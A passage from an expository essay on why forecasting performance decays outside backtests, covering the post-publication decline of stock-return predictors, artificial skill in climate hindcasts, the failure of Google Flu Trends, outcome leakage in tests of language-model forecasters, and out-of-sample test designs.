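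McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this gap to study 97 predictors from 80 papers. A predictor is a characteristic such as momentum, company size or accruals (profits a company has booked but not yet received in cash). For most predictors, they sorted US shares by the characteristic, then measured the return from buying the fifth that the original paper found to do best and selling short the fifth it found to do worst. General rises and falls in share prices mostly cancel out in such a long-short portfolio.

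The original samples averaged 323 months, and another 56 months passed before publication. The average portfolio returned 0.58% a month in the original sample, 0.40% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.26% from then until 2013. To avoid comparing different mixes of predictors, McLean and Pontiff give each one its own average in a regression:

return = predictor's own average + a × (after sample, before publication) + b × (after publication) + noise

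"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" estimates that predictors' average returns were 0.150 percentage points a month lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 0.337 points lower after publication, than they were in-sample. Relative to the in-sample average of 0.582% a month, these are declines of 26% and 58%.

### Dividing the decline between bias and trading

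McLean and Pontiff use "statistical bias" for anything that inflates a result only in the original sample, including selection and overfitting. This inflation should disappear as soon as the sample ends. Some investors may also learn of the result before publication, at a conference or from a draft, and their trading would lower returns too. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline between the end of the sample and publication as the most that bias can explain, and the other 32 points of the 58% decline after publication as the least that trading by readers can explain.

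This subtraction is valid only if bias vanishes completely when the sample ends, only readers' trading changed the true returns between the two periods, and early trading lowers returns, which it may not do at first.

It also treats an estimate as a known number. The standard error of a is 0.077, or 13% of the in-sample return, so the 95% interval for the first decline runs from about zero to 52%. The regression table marks this coefficient as significant at the 1% level, but −0.150/0.077 is −1.95, which just misses the 5% level. The estimate also changed with the choice of predictors. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 characteristics, the declines were about 10% and 35%, and the first was not distinguishable from zero.

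The evidence for some further decline after publication is better. The difference between a and b is significant at the 5% level, and so is the return that remains. To check whether all predictors weakened over time, McLean and Pontiff subtract the average return of all the predictors in the same month, much as Liu subtracts the peer average for bank strategies. This removes the effect of any market-wide change that hurt every predictor equally. The declines become 31% and 53%, so the extra fall at publication shrinks from 32 percentage points to about 22.

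The year-by-year returns are less informative. In the first year after the sample, returns were about the same as before. They were then more than 0.2 points a month lower until two years after publication, 0.41 and 0.43 points lower in the third and fourth years after publication, and 0.21 points lower in the fifth. If the standard error for 56 months is 0.077, the standard error for one year should be around 0.077 × √(56/12), or 0.17. The first-year result is therefore compatible with an immediate drop of 0.15 points a month, and the larger declines in years three and four could also be due to chance.

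### Signs that investors trade on published results

If publication attracts traders, it should affect trading volume and short selling as well as returns. McLean and Pontiff found that trading volume in the shares the portfolios hold was about 19% higher after publication, after allowing for the general rise in volume. Short selling also changed as expected. In the original samples, shares predicted to do badly had 0.14 percentage points more of their stock sold short than shares predicted to do well. The gap rose to 0.31 points between the end of the sample and publication, and to 0.46 after publication. More than half of the increase came before publication, which supports the idea that some investors learn about the predictors early. However, this test does not control for time, and short selling grew throughout the market in these decades.

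McLean and Pontiff also point out that predictors with higher in-sample returns fell further, as they would if traders went for the most profitable ones. Their regression gives little support to this explanation, because nearly all of the extra fall happened before publication. For each extra point of in-sample return, a predictor lost another 0.53 points before publication and 0.55 points after. Regression to the mean would produce such a fall without any trading. The additional drop at publication was about 0.17 points a month for both strong and weak predictors.

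Traders should also reduce a predictor's returns least where trading is expensive or risky, and the evidence supported this prediction better. Predictors that rely on small, illiquid or volatile shares had higher returns than other predictors after publication, though some of them had higher returns beforehand as well.

Before publication, a predictor's return tended to move with the average return of other unpublished predictors, with a coefficient of 0.75, and had no relation to the return of published ones. After publication, the coefficient on unpublished predictors fell below 0.1 and the coefficient on published ones rose to about 0.64. One explanation is crowding, which happens when many investors hold the same positions. The same funds may trade on many published predictors at once, buying into all of them when they receive money and selling out of all of them when customers withdraw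 it.

When investors crowd into a published predictor, their money reduces the mispricing they are trying to exploit, so average returns fall. Crowded predictors may also lose money together. A fund that spreads its money over ten of them would not see this risk in its backtest if most of the history predates the crowd.

### The gain on the way to a lower return

Trading on a predictor can raise its return before lowering it. Suppose a strategy always holds shares priced 10% below their fair value and earns 0.5% a month as that gap closes. Other investors learn about it and buy the same shares until the discount is only 4%. For a share with a fair value of 100, the price rises from 90 to 96, a gain of 6.7%, or about 13 months of the old return. Afterwards, the smaller gap closes at the same proportional rate, so the strategy earns about 0.2% a month.

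The economist Julien Pénasse has built a model of alpha decay around this one-off repricing. Like the rise in valuations that Arnott and colleagues subtract from factor returns, the gain will not recur. If traders discovered the pattern before academics did, the repricing may fall inside the original sample and inflate the average return there, even if nobody searched for a good result. If it falls between the end of the sample and publication, it will raise returns in that period. The 26% decline would then understate the bias, because McLean and Pontiff assume that early trading lowers those returns.

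The effect should be large for predictors whose holdings change slowly, such as a low price relative to book value, and small for a predictor based on last month's return, because its holdings change before they can rise much. In an earlier version of their paper, McLean and Pontiff found some evidence that returns fell less after publication for slow predictors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

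### The case for a small bias

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) argues that bias accounts for much less than 26% of published returns. The argument starts from the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant when its t-statistic exceeds about 2, and a worthless predictor has a 5% chance of producing a t-statistic that far from zero in either direction. If researchers had tried many worthless predictors and published only the lucky ones, most published t-statistics would be just above 2.

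Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 207 published predictors, of which 121 had t-statistics above 3, 74 above 4 and 26 above 6. Luck would produce about one t-statistic beyond 4 in every 16,000 worthless predictors, so no plausible amount of searching could produce 74 of them.

They turn this into a correction using regression to the mean. In units of standard errors, the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, and journals publish only results above 2, the best estimate is

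true value ≈ measured t-statistic × (1 − 1/(1 + σ²))

A σ of about 3 fits the spread of the published results, so the reduction, which statisticians call shrinkage, is 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%.

Chen and Zimmermann report similar figures from other teams. They calculate a shrinkage of about 13% from the estimates in Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's 2023 paper on whether finance has a replication crisis, which models the returns themselves. They assume 35 years of data and a volatility of 10% a year, which gives each predictor's average monthly return a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. True returns vary among predictors with a standard deviation of 0.36 points, so noise makes up 0.14²/(0.14² + 0.36²), or 13%, of the total variance.

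Chen and Zimmermann also base their argument on the timing of the decline. Returns in their data were about 25% lower three years after the sample ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. A predictor's return in one month barely predicts its return three months later, so the effect of luck in the original sample should disappear within months, and a decline that is still growing in the tenth year must have some other cause. They attribute about 12 percentage points of the eventual 50% decline to bias and the other 38 to real changes in expected returns.

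Part of this slow decline comes from averaging, because each point on the curve covers the previous three years. Even a sudden drop on the day the sample ended would take three years to appear in full. Averaging does not explain why the decline deepens from 25% to 50% after the third year, so this later decline is the stronger part of the argument.

The model also treats each published predictor as a single test, whereas a researcher may try several versions of the same idea, with different cut-offs or weights, and report the best. Reporting the best of five versions with a correlation of 0.75 would raise the expected t-statistic by √0.25 × 1.16, or about 0.6, which is 16% of the average of 3.55 in McLean and Pontiff's sample. The model would count most of this increase as real return, and rebuilding the predictor by the same method would reproduce it. The difference between Chen and Zimmermann's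 12% and McLean and Pontiff's 26% could therefore come from early trading, from this kind of search or from sampling error.

Even when the bias is small, an investor may not be able to earn the published return. Chen and Zimmermann find that returns fall by about 25% if the portfolio changes its holdings once a year instead of monthly, by about the same if it avoids the smallest companies, and by roughly 35% if it weights shares by market value. They reasonably attribute these declines to liquidity rather than bias.

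They also limit their claim to predictors that rank one share against another, which excludes predictors of whether the whole market will beat cash. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov rebuilt 21 market predictors that had worked in the original papers. Only 10 pointed in the same direction as before, and none was significant at the 1% level. Researchers have far less data when they predict one market instead of thousands of shares, so luck can affect their results more.

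### Are most published factors false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu were much more pessimistic in 2016. They collected 296 published factors with significant results and argued that most findings in financial economics are probably false. They were concerned about tests that were never published. When Chen and Zimmermann simulate the baseline model that Harvey and colleagues estimated, about 1,170 tested factors produce roughly 300 significant ones. That suggests researchers tried about four factors for each one they published, and more if some significant results also went unpublished.

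Harvey and colleagues then applied stricter tests that allow for a large number of trials. Depending on the test, between 80 and 158 of the 296 factors failed. They called the failures likely false discoveries.

Chen and Zimmermann object that a factor can fail a strict test and still be real. A test that makes even one false positive unlikely among hundreds of factors will reject many true ones. In Harvey and colleagues' own model, only about 9% of factors above the usual threshold have no true return, and 81% of those that pass the usual threshold but fail the stricter threshold of 3 are real. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that the model implies 13% shrinkage in published results, almost the same as in their own work.

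Chen and Zimmermann have the better argument on this point, because the estimates they use against the claim come from the people who made it. But the warning still applies to the weaker results. Factors between the two thresholds have measured returns of 2 to 3 standard errors but true returns averaging about 1.6, so their published returns are too high by considerably more than 13%. Nearly a third of the 207 predictors that Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt have t-statistics in that range.

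A well-known study by Hou, Xue and Zhang reported that 65% of 452 predictors failed to replicate. But according to Chen and Zimmermann, the original papers had clearly shown a significant return for only about 26% of those predictors, so many of the failures matched the original results.

### Why recent publications decay more

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*) looked for features that predict which strategies will decay most. They rebuilt 72 published strategies with US data up to April 2014 and focused on the 60 that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original sample. After publication, the median strategy kept 55% of its original Sharpe ratio.

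The year of publication was by far the best predictor of decay, explaining about 30% of the variation between strategies. Their fitted line is

share of the Sharpe ratio kept = 1.0 − 0.05 × (publication year − 1990)

A strategy published in 1990 should keep all of its ratio, one published in 2000 half, and one published in 2010 nothing.

Falck and colleagues suggest two explanations for why newer strategies decay more. If the number of real predictors is limited and researchers found the obvious ones first, later researchers would have had to search harder, and more of their discoveries would be luck. The formulas did become more complicated over time. The other explanation is that hedge funds grew enormously over these decades and trading became cheaper, so investors may now trade on a newly published strategy much sooner.

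As with the smart beta funds, a few bad years could also explain the decline. A strategy published in 1993 has a live record of two decades, while one published in 2008 has only the years up to 2014. Comparing old and new strategies over the same calendar years would help to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

To separate the effects of overfitting from those of trading, Falck and colleagues combined six measures into an overfitting score and four into a trading score. The overfitting measures include the number of operations in the formula and how much the Sharpe ratio drops without the most profitable 0.1% of positions. The trading measures include the size and liquidity of the shares involved. Taken separately, the overfitting score explains 15% of the variation in decay and the trading score explains 11%. When the regression also includes publication year, the trading score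 adds almost nothing, but the overfitting score still helps explain decay.

This is weaker evidence against trading as an explanation for the decline than it looks, because if hedge funds make newer strategies decay faster, the publication year already captures most of the trading effect and leaves little for the score to explain. Liu cites the study as attributing most of the decline to overfitting, but Falck and colleagues conclude in the 2021 version that both overfitting and trading contribute.

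Falck and colleagues suggest that performance falls too quickly around publication for trading to be the cause. The drop they find begins about a year and a half before publication. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, however, the data ended nearly five years before publication, and drafts went online about one year before. If the gap is similar in Falck and colleagues' sample, a drop caused by overfitting should have begun some three years earlier than the one they found. A fall shortly before publication fits the circulation of drafts better, although averaging strategies with different gaps could hide an earlier, smaller drop.

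The strategies can also be tested in foreign markets, whose data the original researchers mostly did not use. In eight stock markets outside the US, the strategies kept on average only 11% of their original Sharpe ratios. But those markets have far fewer stocks, and a smaller portfolio is less diversified. Falck and colleagues adjust for this in two ways, one giving 41% and the other 73%. These results cannot establish the cause of the decay either, because they cover 2002 to 2018, when most of the strategies had already been published.

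### Published predictors against 29,000 mined ones

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022, still under revision in 2025), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann asked what the academic process adds to a mechanical search. They formed about 29,000 ratios and scaled changes from 242 accounting and market variables, without regard to economic meaning. For each of 173 published predictors, they selected all the mined ratios with a t-statistic beyond 2 in that predictor's original sample, which gave around 6,000 comparisons per predictor.

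After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 52% of their returns and the mined ones kept 50%. Returns in both groups also declined at a similar speed.

The mined ratios did well because many accounting ratios really predict returns. When Chen and colleagues ran the same test on 3,160 portfolios formed from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the best performers earned about nothing in later years, like the best of Bailey's random price series. With accounting data only up to 1980, the mining procedure picked out company investment, share issues, inventory growth and other themes, most of which academics published decades later.

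Peer review therefore does not seem to protect investors from decay any better than a simple statistical threshold. It may still have benefits that this comparison misses. Accountants and data providers had already chosen which variables were worth recording, so even the mechanical search relied heavily on human judgement.

Predictors backed by economic theory held up no better than the others. In theory, a predictor that pays investors for taking risk should last, because those who read about it still don't want to bear the risk. About a fifth of the published predictors came with such an explanation. They lost 71% of their returns, compared with 42% for the others, though this difference is only marginally significant. Only 25 predictors were supported by a mathematical model, and those with more rigorous models kept less of their return. With so few cases, that pattern may be chance, but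 it gives no reason to pay extra for a strategy because it comes with a theory.

The comparison also bears on McLean and Pontiff's conclusion. Journals never published most of the mined ratios, so if publication reduced the published predictors' returns by a third, the mined ones should have held up better. Several explanations could reconcile the results. The effects of less bias from peer review and more trading after publication might roughly cancel out. Or traders who read about inventory growth may also have removed the profits from hundreds of similar ratios in the mined group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, writing in the conclusion of a newer version that published ideas account for much of what the mined predictors capture (quoted on a Japanese economics blog by himaginary, 2026, in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*).

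The decay may instead come from a change that affected the whole market. When Chen and colleagues add a single break in 2004 to their regression, returns after that year are lower by 60% of the original average. The decline at the end of the original sample, which was 42% without the break, disappears for predictors without a risk-based explanation. They connect the break with the spread of information technology. Returns on the ratios mined from data up to 1980 also showed no average decay between 1981 and 2004, then fell steeply. McLean and Pontiff's monthly comparison did find a separate effect of publication, but their data ended in 2013.

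### What the estimates share and where they part

| Source | Decline due to bias | Total decline |
|---|---|---|
| McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft | about 10% | about 35% |
| McLean and Pontiff, final version | at most 26% | 58% |
| The same, compared within each month | at most 31% | 53% |
| Chen and Zimmermann | about 12% | about 50% |
| Falck and colleagues | not separated | 45% (median, Sharpe ratio) |
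| Chen and colleagues, published predictors | not separated | 48% |
| Chen and colleagues, mined predictors | not separated | 50% |

Nobody in this debate finds that the typical published predictor was pure luck or that it kept its full return. The estimates of the total decline are close together, apart from the one in the 2013 draft. Halving a published return would have been about right on average before trading costs, whichever explanation is correct. For the smart beta indexes, halving would still have left too high an estimate, because their average alpha disappeared altogether.

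The cause of the decay matters more for an unpublished predictor. If readers' trading causes most of the decay, a fund that keeps its discovery secret can expect to keep most of the return. If markets have become more efficient since about 2004, secrecy won't help, and a backtest that relies on the 1980s and 1990s overstates future returns even if its designer tried only one rule.

Deciding between these explanations requires knowing when returns fell. They would fall at the end of the sample if the cause was bias, around publication if it was readers' trading, and in the same calendar years for all predictors if something affected them all. In the newer version that himaginary quotes, Chen and colleagues say that predictor returns are too noisy to tell. A rough calculation supports them. Distinguishing a bias of 12% from one of 26% means detecting a difference of 0.08 percentage points a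 month. For that difference to equal two standard errors, McLean and Pontiff would have needed about three and a half times as much data from the period between the end of the sample and publication. That would take around 340 predictors as unrelated to one another as their 97, and Chen and Zimmermann's collection has 207.

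## Retrospective forecasts in climate science, epidemiology and language models

A published stock-market predictor may weaken because traders compete its profits away. This cannot happen to a forecast of ocean temperatures, because knowing that the Pacific will warm does not stop it from warming. If such forecasts also do worse live than on past data, the cause must be selection, hindsight or a change in the world.

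### Choosing climate predictors on the full record

Climate scientists call a forecast made for a past date a hindcast. They start a model from the conditions recorded on that date, run it forward for up to a year and compare the result with what happened. They rely on hindcasts because real forecasts accumulate slowly. Much of the research concerns El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, and La Niña, the corresponding cooling. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, note that only a handful of major events of each type have occurred since regular forecasting began in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers call hindcast skill that a real forecast could not attain "artificial skill".

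One source of artificial skill is the choice of predictors. To forecast summer monsoon rainfall in India, for instance, a researcher looks for spring measurements that have tracked it in the past. *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* (DelSole, 2010) includes a chart of 20 candidate climate indices, including several measures of Pacific temperature and the air pressure at Darwin and Tahiti, with a line marking 5% significance. If all 20 were independent and had no predictive value, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would cross the line.

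Researchers often check such a predictor by cross-validation, in which they leave out each year in turn and forecast it with a rule fitted to the other years. In *Artificial Skill due to Predictor Screening*, DelSole and Shukla (2009) showed that this check fails if the researcher has already used all the years to choose the predictor. They picked series of random numbers that happened to correlate with the quantity they wanted to forecast, and the resulting rules appeared skilful in cross-validation. They concluded that several published schemes, including ones for monsoon rainfall and Atlantic hurricanes, would probably look no better than a forecast without skill once the screening was taken into account.

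By a rough calculation, the best of 20 worthless predictors tested on 40 years of data should have a correlation of about 0.35 with rainfall, and so appear to explain 12% of its variance. Cross-validation lowers this only to about 8%, because it re-estimates the slope each time but keeps the same predictor. In years outside the sample, the squared errors of forecasts from this predictor would be about 12% larger than those from always forecasting average rainfall.

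### Hindsight in the correction of climate models

Hindsight can also inflate a hindcast when nobody has searched for anything. A climate model starts close to the observed temperature and then drifts towards its own preferred climate. Forecasters correct for this by subtracting the model's average:

forecast anomaly = model's forecast − model's average forecast for the same month and lead time

The lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the date it predicts. Risbey and colleagues call the correction fair if the average comes only from earlier forecasts, and unfair if it uses observations from after the forecast began. They tested nine models on Pacific temperatures from 1999 onwards, taking the unfair average from the test period itself and the basic fair one from 1982–1998.

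The drift had changed between the two periods. At a lead time of six months, one model's fairly corrected forecasts were about 1°C too warm, twice the 0.5°C anomaly that defines an El Niño. The unfair correction removed this error, which no forecaster in 1999 could have known about. For the four most affected models, the unfairly corrected forecasts were closer to the observed temperature in about 80% of comparisons at that lead time. The choice of correction also changed how the models ranked, and two of the most skilful under the unfair correction were among the least skilful under the fair one.

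Some researchers try to make the unfair method acceptable by leaving out the years around each forecast. Risbey and colleagues left out seven years and got almost the same results, because the remaining years still came from the test period.

The 80% figure probably overstates the disadvantage of a working forecaster, who would update the average as new forecasts came in. The models did somewhat better when Risbey and colleagues allowed these updates, but at three months ahead they were still at best about as good as a simple linear regression.

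The study also contains an example of a regime effect. From 1999, the models beat the regression at forecasting the start of an El Niño. This advantage disappeared when Risbey and colleagues swapped the two periods, correcting the models on the later years and testing them on the earlier ones. For La Niña, the models beat the regression only in the earlier years. The models' errors drifted warm in the later period, which helped their El Niño forecasts and hurt their La Niña forecasts, and drifted cool in the earlier period, which had the opposite effect. The later test period included only about half a dozen El Niño starts, so a researcher who saw only those years could easily have mistaken the drift for skill.

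### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. It estimated current rather than future illness, but was useful because official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late. In a 2009 paper in *Nature*, Ginsberg and colleagues described how Google compared 50 million common search terms with CDC data from 2003 to 2007 and kept 45. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures across nine regions. On the next season's data, which Google had held back, the correlation was 0.97.

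Google Flu Trends performed much worse live than it had in retrospective tests. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it that autumn. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were about twice the CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

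The failure in 2009 looks like overfitting. Google had about 128 weekly observations for each region. If the weeks were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated search terms would have an expected correlation of about 0.46 with one region's data, far short of 0.90. But flu rises every winter, and so do searches for many other things. The data covered only four winters, so a term unrelated to illness could match them well. Lazer and colleagues mention that Google had to remove terms about high school basketball. A model that partly detected winter would pass a test on one more ordinary winter and then fail when a pandemic began in spring.

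Overfitting to chance should make estimates too high in some weeks and too low in others, but the estimates after 2011 were too high for nearly two years. That suggests people were searching more for the same amount of flu. Lazer and colleagues point to changes in Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. News about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search. Overfitting and changes in search behavior are hard to separate completely, because terms that Google chose because they matched the flu season were more likely to respond to something other than flu. Nobody could rerun those years without the changes to the search engine to see how much each problem contributed.

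Lazer and colleagues found that projecting forward from the CDC's delayed reports gave an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, showing that the searches did add information. Google could therefore have avoided much of the decay by regularly recalibrating its estimates against the CDC data.

### How outcomes leak into tests of language models

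A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text, and its training cutoff is the date after which it should have seen no more. Researchers test such models as forecasters by asking for the probability of events whose outcomes are already known. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

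A backtest of this kind works only if nothing reveals the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak. One dataset contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes", so its inclusion reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues found such clues in at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another. Questions written from old news stories are also suspect, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that these flaws inflated any published result.

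Many forecasting systems search the web, so researchers who backtest them try to keep out later information by limiting searches to pages from before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these limits on about 390 questions, fetching roughly 100 pages for each. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One page, a database of missile tests, dated from 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. Other old articles had current headlines in the sidebar. About 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025, so leakage seems to get worse as a backtest goes further back.

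El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, the score was 0.108. The test measured a bad case, because it used only questions with a page that gave away the answer and removed the clean pages that would normally dilute its influence.

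Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, measured the effect with a more realistic mixture of pages. Four models answered the same 300 questions with no search, with a date-limited search, and with a date-limited search plus a second model that removed results containing later information. GLM-5, one of the four, scored 45, 72 and 56 out of 100, respectively. The extra filter lowered the four models' scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points. In the main benchmark, which used the filter, the best and worst of 27 model configurations differed by only 11 points, so the filter could affect a score more than the choice of model.

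The filter discarded nearly 60% of the results, including some legitimate ones such as published schedules, so leakage probably accounts for only part of the drop. An audit still found later facts in 1.37% of the results that passed the filter. If a model reads eight results per question and the leaks are spread evenly, about one forecast in ten would involve a leaked fact.

A language model asked to forecast a past event may have read about the outcome during training. Telling it to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructing nine models to use only information from before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap between their scores on events before and after their training cutoffs. Forecasts still benefited from knowledge of the outcome even when the models' explanations mentioned no later events. A trading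 strategy that relies on a language model's judgement has the same problem in any backtest covering years before the model's cutoff.

Even partial knowledge of the outcome can distort a forecast's score. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error drops by three-quarters, to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its squared error.

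They also planted leaks by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. Scores did not improve on questions with no planted document, so the benefit came from the leaked outcomes and not from the extra training.

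### Before and after the training cutoff

The obvious test for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with 477 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found that the models' average Brier score was 0.11 for events before their cutoffs and 0.24 for events after, hardly better than always answering 50%.

Two checks by Li, Wang and colleagues make it unlikely that harder questions in the later set explain much of the gap. First, human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Second, they compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that were new to both.

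Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no fall in accuracy on later events. They gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. The four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on events up to the end of 2024, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on events from 30 June 2025 onwards (lower is better). Three of the four have listed cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so their training data may cover some of the later events. But Opus 4.1, with a listed cutoff of March 2025, also improved, from 0.211 to 0.183.

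The two Qwen models are a useful control because both periods came after their cutoff of October 2023. They improved by 0.030 and 0.021 in the later period, so the later questions were apparently easier. Opus 4.1 improved by about the same amount, 0.028, so there is no sign of leakage. The Polymarket sample includes many small markets on subjects such as sports and cryptocurrency prices. Their outcomes may rarely appear in the training data, whereas Metaculus tournament questions tend to be about events that newspapers cover.

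A model's performance can also fall without leakage or harder questions, because the model knows most about the period just before its cutoff and this knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on events at least 30 days after their cutoffs, when none could have read the answers. Four still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 relative to human crowds. Anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly judged these four to be contaminated.

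Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from this loss of recent knowledge. They look instead for a sudden jump at the cutoff, because memorised outcomes stop there at once, while knowledge should go out of date gradually. Among the leading models they tested as forecasters, only GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump, of 0.078, compared with live forecasts from related models. That estimate rests on 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump that could be due to chance. For the other models tested, the test could reliably detect only jumps of roughly 0.05 or more, so smaller leaks remain possible.

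### Live forecasts

Live tests avoid leakage, because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a series of contests between forecasting bots and professional forecasters at Metaculus. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
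| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from a tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported the first AI win in the seasonal Metaculus Cup.

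ForecastBench, another live test, has a similar history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. By July 2026, several models were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since superforecasters are its business, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus contests don't have this problem, because the professionals take part in each season, and their results also suggest near-parity between the professionals and the best bots as a team.

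Some researchers had claimed parity much earlier, based on backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting those claims because information about the outcomes may have leaked into the backtests. The early live results justify this caution, since the professionals won all four contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, three of them by a significant margin. The later improvement does not show how a fixed forecasting system performs after launch, because developers keep entering newer models.

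### Decay without competition

| | Seasonal climate | Google Flu Trends | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can hold fixed | The model and the dates, while changing the correction | The official flu figures, but not search behaviour or the search engine | The model and the questions, while adding or removing leaked information |
| Wait for live outcomes | Months, with few major events per decade | One to two weeks, but only one normal season a year | Days to years, depending on the question |
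| Worse outside the backtest? | Usually, when the correction no longer uses hindsight | Yes, by a large margin | Often, but not in every sample |

All three fields show that forecast performance can decay even without competition from traders. The size of the drop is not comparable across fields, and competition may still add to the decay in markets.

Climate scientists and language-model researchers can run experiments that are impossible with investment products, because nobody can launch the same fund both with and without an overfit backtest. Risbey and colleagues changed only the correction, so the difference in skill had to come from hindsight. Zhang and Stadie could likewise isolate the effect of leaked outcomes.

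Frequent outcomes provide less evidence than their number suggests when many depend on the same event. Google Flu Trends had a new result every week, but those weeks fell within a few winters, and a language model can answer hundreds of questions that all depend on one election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who treats an evenly balanced election as certain has a 50% chance of doing extremely well on such a set. So even though live testing removes the leaks, the best of many entrants may still have been lucky.

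## Testing on data that were not used to choose the strategy

If designers inflate a backtest by choosing the rule on the same data they report, the obvious remedy is to test the rule on other data. Researchers do this in four main ways, shown here for someone who has fifteen years of returns:

| Design | Use of the fifteen years | What can still leak | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | Ten to choose the rule, five to test it | What the researcher knows about the last five years, and every repeated look at them | Severe overfitting to the first ten years |
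| Walk-forward test | Five to start, then ten of testing and refitting | The results of earlier walk-forward tests | The same, and whether refitting keeps up with change |
| Repeated cross-validation | All fifteen for both purposes, in different splits | Later data, which help to choose rules for earlier years | Whether the choice of rule depends on the years used |
| Frozen rule | None, because the test starts now | Nothing about the outcomes | Anything that lowers live performance, but slowly |

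The list runs roughly from weakest to strongest, though the order of the middle two depends on the question.

### A single hold-out

A researcher sets aside some of the data as a hold-out, chooses a rule using the rest, and tests that rule once on the hold-out. If the researcher knows nothing about the hold-out beforehand, the result is unbiased however many rules they tried on the earlier data, because luck in those years does not carry over. The number of rules tried matters only if the researcher compares them on the hold-out itself, so Bailey and colleagues go too far when they object, in their companion paper on the probability of backtest overfitting, that a hold-out ignores the number of trials.

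Their other objections are stronger. Price data are public, so the researcher has probably already seen the hold-out years. Even someone who has never run a test on 2008 knows that shares crashed that year, and may therefore favour rules that sell when volatility rises. Holding out the latest years also means designing the strategy without the data most like the future, while holding out the earliest years means testing it on the least relevant period.

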